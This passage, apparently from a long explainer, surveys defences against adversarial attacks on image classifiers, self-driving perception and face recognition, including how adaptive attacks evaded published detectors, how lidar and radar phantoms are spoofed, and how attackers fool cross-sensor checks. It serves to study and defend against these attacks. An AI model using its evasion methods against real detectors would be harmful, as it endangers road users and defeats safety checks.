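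Some early successes came from quirks of the data. The digit images have blank borders, and ordinary attacks leave faint marks there. The detector that looked for rare patterns of variation mostly detected those marks. On photographs, which have no blank borders, it could not tell manipulated images from natural ones.

The detector that switches off random units held up best, but the first test made it look more secure than it was. Carlini and Wagner's first attack failed, with 60 percent of the images still caught, because the detector's score varied too wildly for the search to follow. They then searched for an image that gets the target label from many copies of the network at once, each with random units switched off, and 98 percent of the attacks succeeded. On photographs, the change had to be five times larger than without the detector, but it remained imperceptible. SentiNet and X-Detect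 also withstood most evasion attempts by their own designers, but this is weak evidence because a better attack might have succeeded.

Hiding the trained detector from the attacker helped little. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, computed the attack on a network trained on one half, and tested it on a network trained on the other. Against the detector with the extra label, 98 percent of the attacks worked, the same share as against an unprotected network. This result is relevant to the plan to give each product its own key, although none of the ten detectors had one.

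Designers have since tested their work more carefully. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences, including several detectors. Nearly all the designers had tried an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13 defences with known tools and simpler attacks than the designers had used. One technique worked well against many detectors. The attacker alters a picture of, say, a cat until an inner layer of the network responds to it as it does to a natural picture of a dog. A detector that reads this layer then finds nothing unusual. Nasr, Carlini, Shumailov and colleagues criticise the testing of defences for language models on similar grounds.

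All these attacks on image detectors edit the image file directly. A printed pattern has to evade the detector from many distances and angles, which leaves the attacker less freedom. It is unclear how much less, since the patterned clothes evaded NAPGuard in almost every real photograph.

### A proof that detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a reason to expect that better detectors would be broken too. He proves that anyone who has a detector that withstands every attack up to a certain size can build a classifier that withstands every attack up to half that size. Researchers have worked on robust classifiers for years with limited success, so a claim to have a very robust detector deserves as much doubt as a claim to have a very robust classifier.

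The proof needs a measure of the distance between two images, such as the largest change to any pixel. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. A detector that rejects everything is not robust under this definition, because it rejects x instead of labeling it correctly.

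The new classifier first runs the detector on the incoming image. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector does not reject, and returns the label the detector gives it. If there is none, the classifier guesses.

Suppose the detector is robust at ε on x, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z. If the detector accepts z, its label is correct because z lies within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search will find an image the detector accepts, since x itself is one and lies within ε/2 of z. The search may stop at a different image, w, but w is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x, so by the triangle inequality w is at most ε from x. The detector accepted w, so its label for w is correct. The classifier is therefore right in both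 cases.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender sends each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because neither turns one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer valid message. Tramèr's classifier also searches for the nearest acceptable input.

Conversely, a proof shows that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector for ε that rejects every image with a differently labelled image within ε/2. This detector may reject more ordinary images, since it accepts only those that the classifier handles robustly.

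Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. One detector for the small colour photographs was reported to handle 75 percent of images correctly at a distance of 2.9. That would imply a classifier that gets 75 percent right at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30 percent. The claims in 12 of 14 papers implied a classifier far better than any that existed, and none of the papers mentioned this. One paper claimed to detect attacks on handwritten digits at a distance greater than the average gap between an image and the nearest image of a different digit, which is enough for an attacker to swap one digit for another.

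### What the theorem leaves open

The search in Tramèr's classifier usually takes too much computation to be practical. Even a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and nobody knows an efficient way to find an accepted image among all the possible changes. A practical detector could therefore exist without leading to a practical classifier. Tramèr doubts that this possibility explains the published results, because the search needs no extra training data and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power.

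Results for detectors with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* notes that adaptive attacks have broken most detectors, and presents one with provable performance. When an attacker can change every pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, this detector provably handles 37 percent of the small photographs. A certified classifier reaches 39 percent when the attacker can make only half that change.

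The theorem also doesn't cover patches. People usually measure a patch by the size of the area it covers, and this measure breaks the triangle inequality. A small patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right are each a small change, but a single patch containing both would cover nearly the whole picture. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for patches.

The theorem compares a detector and a classifier that receive the same input, so it also does not limit what extra information can add. A second sensor or a fact from another source may give a system information that the attacker has not altered, which could help it both detect an attack and classify correctly.

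Even where the theorem applies, detection can still work at up to twice the distance that classification can. Anderson and Shumailov's argument is also stronger when the aim is to notice low-effort attacks on many devices, as with the Taboo Trap, but it is a weak reason to expect protection from an attacker who has studied the detector.

### Covering the patch

*Certified detection* comes with a proof that every manipulation of a stated kind and size either fails or raises an alarm, however the attacker designed it. For patches, the proof relies on a mask, a blank square that slides over the picture. In at least one position, the mask must cover the whole patch, so that the patch can't affect the model's output there.

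In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch of up to 32 by 32 covers at most about 2 percent of the area. A mask of 64 by 64 pixels that moves in steps of 32 can start at pixel 0, 32, 64, 96, 128 or 160 along each side, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 positions. At least one of them covers the whole patch, wherever it is. In general, the mask must be at least as wide as the patch plus the step minus one pixel, which here is 32 + 32 − 1 = 63.

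Suppose someone has stuck a patch on a stop sign, and it occupies rows 100 to 131 and columns 50 to 81 of the picture. One of the masks hides rows 96 to 159 and columns 32 to 95, so it covers the patch completely. The classifier runs on all 36 masked copies. In 35 of them at least part of the patch is visible, and in the worst case the classifier labels them all "speed limit". The remaining copy is identical to a masked copy of the clean sign, and the classifier labels it "stop". Because the labels disagree, the detector raises an alarm.

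The guarantee holds only if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every one of the 36 masks. The copy with the hidden patch then always gets the true label, so if all the copies agree, they agree on the true label and the attack has failed. If the condition doesn't hold, a patch might get through. For example, a mask may completely hide a distant traffic light, and the classifier will then give some other label even when there has been no attack.

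In an example set of 1,000 clean pictures, 740 get the correct label on all 36 masked copies, so the guarantee covers them. Another 230 get different labels on different copies, and each of these pictures sets off a false alarm. The last 30 get the same wrong label on every copy, an error the detector cannot catch. The designer can reduce false alarms by ignoring any disagreement in which the model has low confidence. But then the guarantee covers fewer pictures, because the model must give the correct label with high confidence under every mask.

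*Minority Reports Defense* (2020) introduced an early detector of this type, which uses a network trained on partly covered images. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) cautions that some of this detector's assumptions may not hold in practice. PatchGuard++ (2021) saves computation by masking the network's internal features instead of the picture. DetectorGuard (2021) applies certified detection to patches that hide objects from an object detector. It raises an alarm when a robust classifier finds signs of an object where the object detector reports none.

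### How much a guarantee covers

Certified defences can also try to recover the correct label despite the patch. *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes one such defence and compares it with Minority Reports on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for a patch covering 2 percent of the picture. Minority Reports gave a guarantee for up to 74.3 percent of the images. Under the strict rule above, that would mean an alarm or a wrong label for about a quarter of clean images. When both defences labelled around 84 percent of clean images correctly, each gave guarantees for about 60 percent. At that setting, detection covered no more images than recovery, even though detecting a patch is a weaker guarantee than recovering the correct label.

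Recovery takes far more computation than detection. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), recovery requires 666 runs of the classifier per picture, one for each of the 36 masks and one for each of the 630 possible pairs. Detection with the same masks needs only 36 runs.

In the traffic-sign experiment, PatchCleanser's guarantee also depended heavily on training. With ordinary training, it could guarantee the label of only 1.7 percent of the signs with one network and 4.8 percent with another, because the networks misread partly covered signs. Training on masked signs raised these figures to 53.5 and 60.0 percent, while accuracy on clean signs fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. A detector with the same masks could give its guarantee for at least as many signs, because a sign that keeps its label under every single mask and every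 pair of masks also meets the condition for detection. The test used 2,000 images and digital patches covering 2.4 percent of the picture.

All these percentages come from clean test images with known labels. An operator has only the picture from the camera, which may already contain a patch, and cannot check what result the clean version would have given. If the detector raises no alert, either there is no successful attack or the clean picture did not meet the condition. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for label recovery with a method that can confirm that the label of an already patched picture is correct. It does so for 35.1 percent of ImageNet pictures with a patch 16 pixels wide. An earlier method, PatchCURE, failed completely on the same task.

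Larger patches make the condition harder to meet. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes tests with patches from 16 to 112 pixels wide. To hide a 112-pixel patch, a mask has to cover at least a quarter of a 224-pixel picture. The patch also grows in the image as a car approaches it, and halving the distance quadruples its area. The guarantee fails once the patch exceeds the stated size. A small mask also cannot hide either several stickers spread across a sign or a pattern that covers a whole shirt.

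### Guarantees against small changes

A different proof covers slight changes to the whole picture. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the *margin*, the lead of the top label's score over the runner-up. A network's Lipschitz constant L limits how fast its scores can change as the image changes. An attacker who wants to change the label must first use up the margin of the correct label, and has only the rest of the allowed change to build a margin for the wrong one. This gives an upper limit:

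margin of the manipulated image ≤ c · L · ε − margin of the clean image

Here ε is the largest change the guarantee covers, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to all the values, and c is √2. The clean image's margin is unknown but cannot be negative, so the detector raises an alarm when the observed margin is below c · L · ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, this threshold is 0.71. No successful attack of that size can reach a margin of 0.9, so the detector accepts an image with that margin. It raises an alarm for an image with a margin of 0.6, even if the image is clean.

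The full guarantee requires a network built to have a known L. For ordinary networks, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues estimate L separately for each image, which reduces false alarms but proves detection for only some attacks. The table compares the two approaches, but they use different networks and images, so the tests are not equally difficult.

| Change covered (ε) | Known L, small photos: false alarms | Estimated L, ImageNet: false alarms | Estimated L, ImageNet: attacks with proven detection |
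|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 3.6% | 63.0% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 8.2% | 67.3% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 15.4% | 72.3% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 77.5% |

The detector caught every successful attack when L was known, as the proof guarantees, and at least 99 percent when L was estimated. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the detector and tries to give the wrong label as large a margin as possible. On ImageNet, at most 0.9 percent of these attempts both fooled the classifier and escaped the detector. But the proof covered only 12 to 33 percent of the successful attacks until a more careful estimate of L raised this to at least 92 percent. In practice, nobody can tell which alarms the proof covers, because checking requires the clean image.

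The method took 0.42 seconds per ImageNet picture on one graphics processor, or 0.77 seconds with the more careful estimate. An older approach that adds random noise many times took 3.8 seconds.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues give a sticker on a stop sign as an example of the threat, but they tested far smaller changes. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture, shifts each value by about 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Altering every value in a 32-by-32-pixel patch by 0.5 is a change of size 28. At ε = 1 the detector with the full guarantee already rejected 95 percent of clean images, so raising ε to cover stickers would make it reject almost every picture.

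The Taboo Trap also has a version with a guarantee. *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020) presents it as certain to detect changes of some sizes, provided that the images in use resemble the training images. According to Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, however, the guarantee ensures that the detector does not flag clean images, but the detector can still miss attacks.

### Alarms on demand

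A guarantee against missed attacks does not prevent deliberate false alarms. With sliding masks, a patch only has to change the label of some of the masked copies to set off the detector, which is easier than evading it. *PatchCleanser* identifies this as a weakness of Minority Reports, which an attacker can force to withhold an answer every time.

Anderson and Shumailov describe the same problem on a larger scale and call it "stress jamming". Someone could flood a place with manipulated images to push robots and vehicles into their cautious modes. Such images often work on several models, so one printed pattern might affect vehicles from different manufacturers. If each vehicle responds by slowing down and stopping, the pattern could bring traffic to a standstill even if no vehicle misreads a sign. Anderson and Shumailov leave a solution to future research.

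## Can comparing sensors, moments and tasks expose a trick?

An attacker usually designs a manipulation for one view of a scene, such as a particular model, a type of sensor, or a range of distances and angles. A patterned shirt can hide its wearer from a camera's object detector, but the pattern hardly changes how long light takes to return from the cloth, which is what a lidar measures. Stickers can make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign without changing where the sign stands or how it grows in the picture as a car approaches. A *consistency check* compares two or more such views and treats disagreement as a sign of manipulation. To get past it, the attacker has to cause matching errors in every view.

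The views being compared can come from different models, moments or sensors, and some help more than others. Tramèr's theorem still applies when two models process the same picture, but not when a second sensor is added.

### Two models, one picture

Self-driving cars often run several vision models on each camera frame. Object detection draws a labelled box around each object, while *instance segmentation* marks the exact pixels that belong to it. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026), a study from the chipmaker Qualcomm, compares their results.

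An object found by one model matches an object found by the other if they have the same label and overlap enough. Overlap here means the shared area divided by the total area that the two cover, and 50 percent is a typical minimum. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one of them 20 pixels further to the right, share 8,000 of 12,000 pixels, or 67 percent, so they match. The consistency score C combines the share of matched objects in each model's results:

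C_det = matches / objects found by detection

C_seg = matches / objects found by segmentation

C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg)

Suppose detection finds 10 objects, segmentation finds 8, and 6 of them match. The matched shares are 0.60 and 0.75, and their harmonic mean, C, is 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower share. If an attack made the detection model report 100 objects, with the same 6 matches, its share would fall to 0.06 and C to 0.11, while the ordinary average would be 0.41. The detector raises an alarm when C is below a threshold.

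Chen and colleagues paired 6 detection models with 5 segmentation models and tested all 30 pairs on 1,000 pictures from a collection of driving videos. The attack was digital and changed each pixel value by up to 16/255 of its range, using full knowledge of one model in the pair. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, most were above 0.95, and the best reached 0.999.

The method worked best with pairs of similar models, which is surprising because it relies on disagreement. The *backbone*, the part of a network that extracts features from the picture, mattered most. An attack on one model usually also fools another with the same type of backbone. In one such pair, an attack on the detection model cut the segmentation model's average precision from 19.8 to 1.5. But the two models then made different mistakes, reporting different numbers of false objects with different labels and sizes. Similar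 models also agree more on clean pictures, so the gap between clean and manipulated scores is wide. When the backbones were dissimilar, the second model often stayed close to the truth under attack, but the pair also disagreed more on clean pictures.

This result depends on the type of attack, which filled the pictures with false objects. A subtler attack might hide only a stop sign, which would barely lower a score calculated over the whole picture. If segmentation finds ten objects and detection finds all of them except the sign, nine match and C is 0.95. The average score for clean pictures was 0.91 in one of Chen and colleagues' tests, so a threshold high enough to catch the missing sign would also flag many ordinary pictures.

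Chen and colleagues also ran a road test with a printed stop sign designed to fool the detection model. As the test car approached from 50 metres, the detection model missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it. The check detected the disagreement in real time, though the software logged the alert but did not pass it to the driving system. Because the sign was designed to fool only one of the two models, the test is weak evidence of how the check would perform against an attacker who targets both.

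For such an attacker, they computed digital attacks on both models at once. Simply maximising the errors of both gave an average C of 0.34, still far below the clean 0.91, because the errors did not match. They then added a term that rewards similar outputs:

total loss = β × consistency term + (1 − β) × (detection loss + segmentation loss)

A higher weight β makes the attack prioritize agreement more and the size of the errors less. This attack raised C to 0.52 while keeping both models' average precision below 3. At a β of 0.995, the highest value reported, the AUC was 0.95. That is a good result, but the designers tested against their own attack and acknowledge that its formula could be improved. The accuracy figures also match those of a pair with different backbones. The similar pairs that performed best in the main test may be easier to fool in the same way, since an attacker who controls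 one model's features probably controls many of the other's.

### Voting over several frames

A camera on a moving car films the same sign many times, so a detector has several chances to catch a manipulation. Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) apply this idea in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*. They use VisionGuard, the detector that alters a picture slightly and measures how much the classifier's output changes. They run it on each frame in a sliding window and raise an alarm if it flags at least half of the frames.

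If errors in different frames were independent, voting would improve on VisionGuard's results for single photographs of signs:

| Frames in the vote | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 19% |
| 5 | 94% | 5% |
| 11 | 99% | 1% |

But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a clean sign that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause one in the next, and the real improvement will be smaller. Voting can also make a weak detector worse. If a detector catches an attack in only 40 percent of frames, a majority vote over five independent frames catches it 32 percent of the time. In experiments with sticker attacks on road signs, Kaur and colleagues likewise found that longer windows helped more when the detector was more accurate.

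Checks that compare pictures over time rely on perfect tracking, meaning that every picture in the time window shows the same sign. Tracking can fail, as it did in the 2018 Uber collision, when the car's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed her label. These checks therefore need software that keeps an object's history when its label changes.

### Does it move like what it is called?

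Voting evaluates each frame separately and then counts the results. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, which is designed for autonomous vehicles and uses the movement between frames. Because it doesn't examine the pixels, it can respond in the same way to a sticker, a projector or a laser aimed at the camera.

The vehicle's software gives each object a label and a track, a series of boxes that show its position and size over time. A pedestrian's box is usually tall, narrow and near the edge of the picture, while a car ahead has a wider box nearer the middle. PercepGuard feeds the boxes one by one into a *recurrent network*, which updates a running summary with each box and uses it to estimate what kind of object would move this way. If the estimate is "car" but the object detector's label is "person", PercepGuard raises an alarm.

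The network needs about five frames. Man and colleagues convert this to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, but their driving videos had only five frames a second, so the five frames covered nearly a second of movement. At 30 frames a second the network might need more frames, because less changes from one to the next. The false alarm rate was 5 percent, which would mean two false alarms on a street with 40 ordinary objects.

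PercepGuard detected at least 99.6 percent of simulated patch attacks that turned cars into "people" when the attacker did not know about it. An adaptive attacker, who knows about PercepGuard, also tries to change the detection box from wide to tall. Against adaptive attacks, the detection rate fell to 86 percent with the largest patches, which could cover the whole back of most cars in the videos. Man and colleagues also tested attacks on a moving vehicle, using patterns shown on a screen or cast by a projector. PercepGuard caught 43 of these 45 attacks, including some designed to evade it.

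The adaptive attack exploits an ambiguity. If two cars drive at 30 mph, one behind the other, the front car hardly moves in the rear car's camera. A pedestrian seen from a stationary car may hardly move either. Man and colleagues therefore gave the network the vehicle's own speed, from its speed sensor, and its speed relative to the object, which a lidar can measure. A person cannot keep pace with a car at 30 mph, so the false label now conflicts with the speeds unless the attacker falsifies them too. They tested this in a driving simulator, against an attacker able to control several sensors at the same time:

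| Sensors under the attacker's control | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99% |
| Camera and lidar | 98% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85% |
| Camera, lidar and speed sensor | 73% |

The lidar matters little here because the growth of the box already shows how fast the car is approaching. The speed sensor provides information that the camera does not, and an attacker has to get within a few centimetres of the vehicle to tamper with the sensor. The simulator results can't be compared directly with the 86 percent on real videos, so it is unclear how much the speeds helped. The speeds did not reduce the false alarm rate, which was 8 percent in the simulator.

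### When the false track is plausible

Other researchers have obtained much weaker results with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes a test on 147 sequences in which cars were misclassified as pedestrians. PercepGuard had an F1 score of 0.78. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

PercepGuard does worst when an attack doesn't change an object's label. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly shifts an object's bounding boxes so that the car predicts the wrong path for it. PercepGuard detected 4 of 400 such scenes. It wasn't designed to catch this attack, since a car whose position is slightly wrong still moves like a car. *FlyTrap* (2025) challenges PercepGuard more directly with an attack on cameras that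 follow a moving target, including a version built to stay consistent over time. PercepGuard detected 2.8 percent of these attacks, below its usual false alarm rate on ordinary objects.

A fixed object can also give a false impression of movement without any electronics. The camouflage in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) looks different from each angle. As a car drives by, its software wrongly detects the camouflaged vehicle's position shifting smoothly from frame to frame, and the car brakes for no reason. According to the paper, comparing sensors and checking for physically possible movement would reduce the problem but not remove it.

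Attacks that start suddenly are easier to notice. In *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a language model receives seven frames of driving data. In one example, the first three frames contain a stop sign, and from the fourth frame on, the attacker changes its label to "speed limit". The model detects the inconsistency, since one sign cannot turn into another. But a physical sticker on a sign is there from the moment the sign comes into view, so there may be no correct frames to compare with the false ones.

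### Tracking points in the scene

PercepGuard relies on the boxes that the vehicle's software gives it. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) checks the software's account of the scene against the camera picture. It looks for conflicts such as a reported vehicle position that jumps or slowly drifts away from its surroundings, an obstacle that appears or vanishes without a matching change in the picture, or a label that flickers between two objects.

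PhyScout first picks out distinctive points such as corners. It compares a pixel with 16 others on a small circle around it, and keeps the pixel if 12 neighbours in a row differ enough in brightness. When the same point appears in several frames, PhyScout works out its position in three dimensions. It can then predict where the point should appear in the next frame, given how the vehicle says it has moved, and measure the distance to where it actually appears. The horizontal position in the picture is:

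m = f · X / Z + c

X is how far the point lies to the side of the camera, Z is how far ahead it is, f is the focal length in pixels, and c is the centre of the picture. Suppose a false GPS signal shifts the car's reported position half a metre to the left. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a lamp post 20 metres ahead should then appear 1,000 × 0.5 / 20 = 25 pixels further to the right. If the post hasn't moved in the picture, the reported position is wrong. One bad match could be an accident, so PhyScout uses the average error over many points. It applies the same idea inside an object's box. If the software reports that a truck has vanished but the points on the truck are still there, the report conflicts with the picture.

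Xu and colleagues report that PhyScout detected every kind of sensor attack they tried, in under 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. They tested it in a driving simulator and on a real vehicle. PhyScout can also display the mismatched points, so a person could see what caused the alarm. But it depends on one camera. The researchers also exclude darkness, heavy fog, attacks that alter many parts of the scene at once, and signs that someone has covered completely or marked with new symbols.

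### Camera, lidar and radar

Sensors that measure the same thing can check one another more directly. Weimer, Pajic and Lee (2015) consider sensors that each report a range of possible values. If three sensors put an obstacle at 19 to 21, 20 to 22 and 30 to 32 metres, the third conflicts with the other two. With only two sensors, a conflict would show that something was wrong but not which sensor to distrust.

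Vehicles usually combine different types of sensors, according to *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026). Cameras capture detail and colour but work poorly in the dark. Lidar measures distance precisely. Radar measures distance and speed and works in fog and rain, but it produces a coarse picture. Each type has weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

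A lidar sends out a laser pulse and calculates distance from the time the echo takes to return. Light takes about 100 nanoseconds to travel to an object 15 metres away and back, so an attacker whose false pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires creates a point at about that distance. Enough such points can look like a car. Automotive radar sends a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily, and calculates distance from the difference between the echo's frequency and the frequency it is sending when the echo arrives. A transmitter that imitates this wave can create a phantom vehicle, make the radar misread a real one's speed, or hide it from the radar.

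A phantom that exists only in the lidar data doesn't appear in the camera image or produce a radar echo. The vehicle can check for this with *late fusion*, in which each sensor has its own detector and the software combines their results. The software projects the lidar's three-dimensional box onto the camera image and looks for a camera box that overlaps it enough. In *early fusion*, the software merges the sensor data first and runs one detector on the result. This can make better use of faint evidence, but it leaves no separate results to compare, so developers would have to add a consistency check.

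Comparing readings over time can also help expose a trick. *Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection for Sensor Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a detector for lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors that checks the measured distances for errors and tracks how they change over time. The paper's evidence comes from simulation.

Sensors can check one another only on what they both measure. Chen and colleagues point out that only the camera can read traffic signs, lane markings and the colour of traffic lights. Lidar can confirm that a flat object stands by the road, but not what is printed on it. A stored map of speed limits and junctions would be a more useful check on a sign altered with stickers, as long as the map is up to date.

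### A pedestrian made of light

Projections are a good test of these checks because a projected object looks real to a camera but isn't solid. Xu and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a pedestrian projected onto the road made a Tesla brake. A working lidar would have measured flat road where the camera showed a person.

A car with only cameras needs other evidence. GhostBusters, a detector by Ben Nassi and colleagues, uses four small networks to check different properties of a suspected object. The first checks its light, since a projection may be unnaturally bright. The second checks its surface, where the texture of the road or a wall can show through. The third checks for objects in implausible places, such as a road sign on a tree trunk, and the fourth checks for signs of depth. Another model combines the four results. All four networks use the same camera, so this is closer to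 comparing tasks than comparing sensors, and an attacker could try to fool them together.

### Fooling several sensors at once

Khan and colleagues found only seven studies of attacks on systems that combine sensors, and three of those tampered with a single sensor. Yet 16 of the 48 studies recommend combining sensors as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they describe. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, also lists the fragility of combined sensing among the problems researchers have overlooked.

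An attacker can sometimes exploit what one sensor measures badly. A single camera shows a car's direction precisely but its distance only roughly. In a *frustum attack*, the attacker adds false lidar points in the same direction as a real car but at another distance. A cross-check between camera and lidar accepts these points even when it works as designed, because the camera's bounding box fits a car at either distance. The vehicle may then use the wrong distance.

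Some attacks use a physical object that affects every sensor. Khan and colleagues describe one study in which specially made objects misled camera, lidar and radar at the same time. An attacker does not have to synchronise three devices if one object has the right pattern, shape and reflective surface.

An attacker who uses separate devices to fool the camera and lidar will find it difficult to synchronise them. Khan and colleagues propose an attack that combines an infrared image for the camera with false lidar points, and estimate that the two would have to appear within 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 70 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, enough to separate the image of a phantom pedestrian from its lidar points. The attacker must also know roughly how the camera and lidar are mounted, and get enough infrared light through the camera's filter.

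They tested the idea only by editing recorded data. They pasted a pedestrian into the camera image and added matching points to the lidar data, and the model detected a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. But the model was PointPillars, which they describe elsewhere as processing lidar data. The false lidar points alone may have caused the detection, so the test is weak evidence that attacking both sensors together defeats a comparison between them.

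### Stripes that mislead two cameras

Two views can also fail together because of how the system compares them. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and an object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in their pictures. The system finds the same point in both pictures and calculates its distance Z from the shift d:

Z = f · B / d

B is the distance between the lenses. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 20 centimetres apart, a shift of 10 pixels means the object is 20 metres away. If the object has identical stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the system may match a stripe in one picture with its neighbour in the other. This error could change the shift to 15 pixels, making the object seem about 13 metres away, or to 5 pixels, making it seem 40 metres away.

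Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, in conventional algorithms and in AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, part of the car seemed close enough to make an autonomous vehicle brake. A small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place.

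A third algorithm that also matches points between the two pictures might not help, since different algorithms shared the weakness. A lidar would help, because it measures distance without matching patterns. Rampazzi's team instead changed the depth calculation. Their software for conventional algorithms recognises repeated patterns and keeps the system from choosing a wrong match. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the changes in simulation and on a real vehicle.

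Ordinary fences can cause the same error. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for lidar, where a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure. The operator needs to know the cause to decide whether to call a mechanic or the police. Weimer and colleagues criticised earlier detectors for treating faults and attacks alike, and tried to separate the two by allowing for sensors that are sometimes wrong without any attack.

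### What the second view has to be

All these checks depend on the attacker being unable to change every view in a matching way. PercepGuard's detection rate fell from 99 to 73 percent as the attacker gained control of more sensors. The number of views matters less than what it takes to falsify each one. A single pattern can fool two models that share a camera, while falsifying both a camera and a wheel-speed sensor requires two different attacks, one of them from a few centimetres away.

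Adding independent sensors costs money. Cameras are cheaper than lidar and radar, which is one reason many manufacturers prefer them, according to Khan and colleagues. Extra sensors also need power, computing time and precise alignment, since a lidar box that lands in the wrong part of the camera picture will look like a conflict. Comparing two models that the vehicle already runs is much cheaper. Chen and colleagues' pair processed 20 pictures a second, but an attacker has to fool only one camera.

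Each check also adds false alarms. If two independent checks each flag 5 percent of ordinary objects, a system that reacts to either will flag almost 10 percent. Requiring both to flag an object would reduce this to 0.25 percent, but an attack would then need to evade only one of them. An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose by creating an error in just one view. If a car brakes whenever its sensors disagree, a lidar phantom will slow it down even if the cross-check correctly rejects the phantom.

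## How well does detection work in face recognition, where it is already routine?

A face recognition system compares a new picture of someone with a stored one, such as a passport photo. A sharp photograph of the right person will usually match, even if a stranger is holding it up to the camera. If no guard is watching, the system also has to check that a real face is in front of the camera. Border gates, phones and banks that open accounts online have relied on these checks for years.

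In a *presentation attack*, someone shows the sensor a printed photo, a video on a tablet, a mask or a similar object. The attacker may want to pass as another person (impersonation) or to avoid recognition (evasion), for example when entering a casino. *Presentation attack detection*, which vendors usually call liveness detection, looks for such objects.

### Telling a face from a picture of one

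Some clues are in the texture. Printers leave a fine pattern of dots, a screen's pixel grid can produce wavy bands when photographed, and a mask may lack pores. Software can look for these clues in an ordinary picture, though blur and compression can erase them.

Extra hardware provides other evidence. A depth sensor shows that a sheet of paper or a tablet is flat, but this check doesn't catch masks, which aren't flat. An infrared camera helps against screens, which emit almost no infrared light, so a face shown on one doesn't appear in the infrared picture. A phone can also flash a sequence of colours and check the reflections. Flat paper reflects the light differently from a nose and cheeks, and a video recorded earlier won't show the colours in the right order.

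A *challenge* asks the person to perform an action, such as blinking or turning their head. A printed photo can't do this, and if the system picks the action at random, a recording is unlikely to show it. *Active* systems check a person during a live interaction, while *passive* systems judge an existing picture or video. A passive system is sometimes the only option, for instance when a passport office receives a photo taken in a shop.

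### Two error rates

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 defines two error rates. The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks. BPCER is therefore the false alarm rate, and APCER is 100 percent minus the detection rate. If a higher score means more suspicion, and T is the threshold:

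APCER(T) = share of attacks that score below T

BPCER(T) = share of genuine presentations that score T or higher

Both rates depend on the same threshold, so fixing one determines the other. For example, in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested software from the company CyberLink on 619 images of one kind of attack and 21,218 genuine images. The counts below are rounded.

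| Threshold chosen to | Attacks accepted | Genuine images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reject 1% of genuine images | 80 (13%) | 210 (1%) |
| Accept 1% of attacks | 6 (1%) | 4,400 (21%) |

A bank protecting accounts may prefer the second setting, because fraud is expensive and a wrongly rejected customer can try again. Ngan and colleagues expect operators of automatic border gates to limit false alarms instead, since nearly all travellers are genuine and every rejection takes up staff time.

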